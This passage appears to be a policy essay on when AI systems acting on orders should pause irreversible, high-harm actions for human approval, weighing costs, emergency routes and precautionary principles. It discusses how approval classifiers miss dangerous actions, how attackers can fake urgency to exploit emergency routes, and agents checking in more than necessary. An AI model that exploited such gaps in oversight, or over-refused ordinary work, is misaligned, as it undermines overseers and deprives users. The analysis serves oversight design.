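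People may do nothing even when they have the authority, a stop button and plenty of time. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the stop button, and he died ten days later. A two-hour hold should therefore have a named person assigned to look at the order.

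Lengthening a hold improves it only up to a point. According to *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), earlier research on deliberate pauses found that users skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. Suppose the company held its $5 million transfer for a day, and this raised *r* from 50 to 60 percent, *c* to $500 and *D* to $2 million. The hold would then save $30,000 and cost $20,500, so its net benefit would fall from $19,800 to $9,500.

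### Three policies when nobody knows the probabilities

For the most harmful orders, the break-even chance is too small for anyone to check. If an order could do $10 billion of damage and a hold still cost $5,200, the hold would be worth its cost if even one such order in a million was bad. Nobody can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion for an event that has never happened. Gardiner's conditions and Sunstein's two questions are meant for such cases, because neither requires a probability.

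A government could require AI systems to delay every order, or only irreversible orders that could do great harm. Under a third policy, AI systems would delay the same harmful orders, but an approver who is always on call could release urgent ones immediately.

| | Delay everything | Delay irreversible, high-harm orders | The same, with an emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the probabilities unknown? | Rarely, since firms can count routine mistakes | For extreme orders, yes | For extreme orders, yes |
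| Do people care little about what they give up? | No | Yes, except in emergencies | Yes, if the route is fast |
| Does acting at once risk an unacceptable outcome? | For very few orders | Yes | Yes |
| Is the threat realistic? | Yes, but it is mostly minor | Yes for fraud and mass deletion, less clearly for coups | The same |
| How bad is the worst case compared with other outcomes? | Usually a nuisance | Far worse | Far worse |
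| What does the precaution lose? | Speed on every task, and lives in emergencies | Lives in emergencies | Approvers' time, and some late or wrong decisions |

Delaying every action fails both tests. If each delay cost $5, delaying a thousand actions would cost $5,000. Delaying only those that appear irreversible, which were 0.8 percent of Anthropic's sample, would cost $40. The other $4,960 would pay for time to reconsider actions that people could have reversed anyway. Delaying every action would also delay flood warnings.

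The defenders' argument supports delaying only irreversible, high-harm orders better than it supports many of their own examples. Sunstein cites Elster's view that maximin suits choices in which the options have the same best outcome. A ban on nuclear power or engineered crops gives up whatever good the technology would have done, but a two-hour hold on a payment nearly meets the condition, since the supplier still gets the money that afternoon. The company gives up very little by waiting and avoids an outcome it could hardly accept.

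The hold also needn't stop the whole task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether AI agents refrain from acting when they should. Some of its requests turn out to be more serious than they first appear, for instance because they affect a whole team instead of one person. An agent passes these tests if it asks for confirmation, or if it does the safe parts and refuses the dangerous one. A company could likewise hold only the final transfer and let its system prepare the contract, check the account details and draft the payment.

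But a policy with no emergency route can make waiting catastrophic too, as when an official must open a dam's gates within minutes. Maximin then gives no clear reason to wait, and Gardiner's conditions aren't met because waiting doesn't guarantee a tolerable minimum outcome. An emergency route restores that minimum for most urgent orders, but not if the approver is asleep.

Lawmakers haven't treated the policy with an emergency route as obvious, though critics could call it trivial, as Sunstein calls Gardiner's principle. Perez surveyed forty AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. None gave a complete account of when a stopped system could resume.

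Holding orders may also make the probabilities less uncertain. Sunstein quotes American guidance that officials may defer a decision when data are scarce, though delay has costs. He adds that agencies usually can't calculate those costs, because they would need the same information they are waiting for. A company that holds orders can collect some of that information. After a thousand held transfers, it would know how many its staff cancelled and how many suppliers complained, which are rough estimates of *m* × *r* and *e*. It would learn quite a lot about fraud this way, but little about coups. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent that goes ahead despite its uncertainty typically leaves no record of what it didn't know.

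### Where critics and defenders agree

Both sides should accept that AI can act immediately on small, reversible tasks but should hold off on large, irreversible ones that can wait. Anthropic, for example, has adopted a similar standard for its models. In its guidelines for Claude's behaviour, it criticises checking in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks", but it also doesn't want Claude to take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked.

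They may still disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Kaivanto quotes Adam Thierer, an advocate of "permissionless innovation", who would let new technologies go ahead unless someone makes a compelling case that they will cause serious harm. On that view, a company should send large transfers immediately until someone shows that more than one in 480 is bad. Under the Wingspread statement's burden of proof, it should hold them until someone shows that fewer than one in 480 is bad. Records from a trial period would settle this for payments, so the disagreement matters most for orders too rare for any company ever to have records of them.

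### Where they disagree

Catastrophic emergencies divide the two sides most sharply because both can point to a disaster. Of a thousand hypothetical orders to open a dam's gates, five are mistaken or malicious and would flood a town, while another five must be carried out within the hour to prevent a flood. A one-hour hold catches half the bad orders. An on-call approver answers in time in 90% of cases and judges 90% of those correctly. If the approver doesn't answer in time, the order waits an hour. The average numbers of floods are as follows.

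| | From bad orders | From emergencies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| One-hour hold | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Hold with an on-call approver | 0.7 | 0.95 | 1.65 |

The hold alone is worse than no precaution, and the approver prevents about two-thirds of the floods. But an approver no more alert than Anthropic's testers, who refused only 13.6 percent of bad orders, would leave about 4.6 floods, down from five, even if they approved every real emergency. A defender can fairly reply that a dam engineer considering one order will do better than a tester working through dozens of prompts, but neither side has evidence of how much better.

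An emergency route also attracts people who fake emergencies. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes a design for AI agents that lowers the standard for taking up a decision in emergencies, and concedes that an attacker could exploit this by exaggerating the urgency. The same trick works on human approvers. Defenders will want the approver to call someone at the dam before releasing the order, but critics will point out that the call takes time.

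Competition from rivals affects the two sides' calculations differently. In the transfer example, the hold is worthwhile as long as the bank loses less than $19,800 in business for each held payment. But if the customer bears the fraud losses, the bank leaves them out of its calculation, and even a small loss of business would persuade it to drop the hold. Critics of regulation could therefore accept a law requiring every bank to use the hold, since it still passes a cost comparison.

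No such law binds a foreign army. A general may say that any delay could lose a war, which would make *D* catastrophic for every military order. Defenders can answer with their own rule that only plausible threats count. The philosopher Hopster notes that Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". The rule should also apply to fears about delay. The claim that waiting an hour during a missile attack would be fatal passes easily, but the claim that waiting an hour to destroy an archive might lose the war does not.

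Somebody also has to decide which instructions are irreversible and harmful enough to hold. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system that lets people supervise AI agents, an AI model checks whether a person must approve each proposed action. Sending an email or making a purchase requires approval, but a web search doesn't. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a similar model, which blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17 percent of 52 dangerous ones. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could easily be 10 or 30 percent.

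The hold on large transfers would still be worthwhile despite those misses. With a 17 percent miss rate, *r* would fall from 50 to about 41 percent, and the hold would still save nearly $21,000 at a cost of $5,200. The cause of the misses is more worrying. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. When a principal deliberately gives a harmful order, they really have agreed to it, so a classifier that treats agreement as permission will let through the orders that a hold exists to catch. It would have to assess an order by its likely effects, even when the user plainly wants them.

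Reversibility can be hard to judge as well. In Anthropic's study of agents' actions, retrieving and displaying patients' medical records was one of the riskiest groups of actions, with a risk score of 4.4 out of 10. Looking up a record doesn't change it, but nobody can undo its disclosure to a stranger. A company that cancels a software subscription can sign up again, but it may have lost its data. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives cancelling subscriptions as an example of a step that a company would probably want a person to approve.

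A narrow rule can become a broad one when people can't make the distinction it requires. According to Perez, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and worldwide access to the public one returned only on 1 July. A company that couldn't tell harmful orders from harmless ones might likewise hold them all, which is the policy both sides should reject. Critics will therefore want a short, fixed list of orders to hold, such as payments above a certain sum and the deletion of backups, while defenders will worry about what the list leaves out.

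The last disagreement is over what counts as one order. Suppose a company's owner tells her AI system to close 10,000 customer accounts, and each wrongful closure does $500 of harm. If the company assesses the closures separately, each hold saves $2.50 and costs $5, so the system should go ahead without holds. If it treats them as one order, the possible harm is $5 million, and a single hold saves $25,000, as with the transfer. Treating the closures as one order is more sensible, because one person can review the whole instruction in a few minutes.

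The case is harder when the small orders arrive separately. Over a month, a manager might tell the system to move one employee to another office, change another's hours and cut a third's access to files, until everyone who signed a complaint has left. Each order is reversible, and none is large enough to hold. A running total for each principal would expose the pattern, but it would raise Stefánsson's problem with chemicals again, because whether the system holds an order would depend on which orders came before it. Defenders will probably accept that in order to catch the manager. Critics will object that the total would also flag an honest manager reorganising her department.
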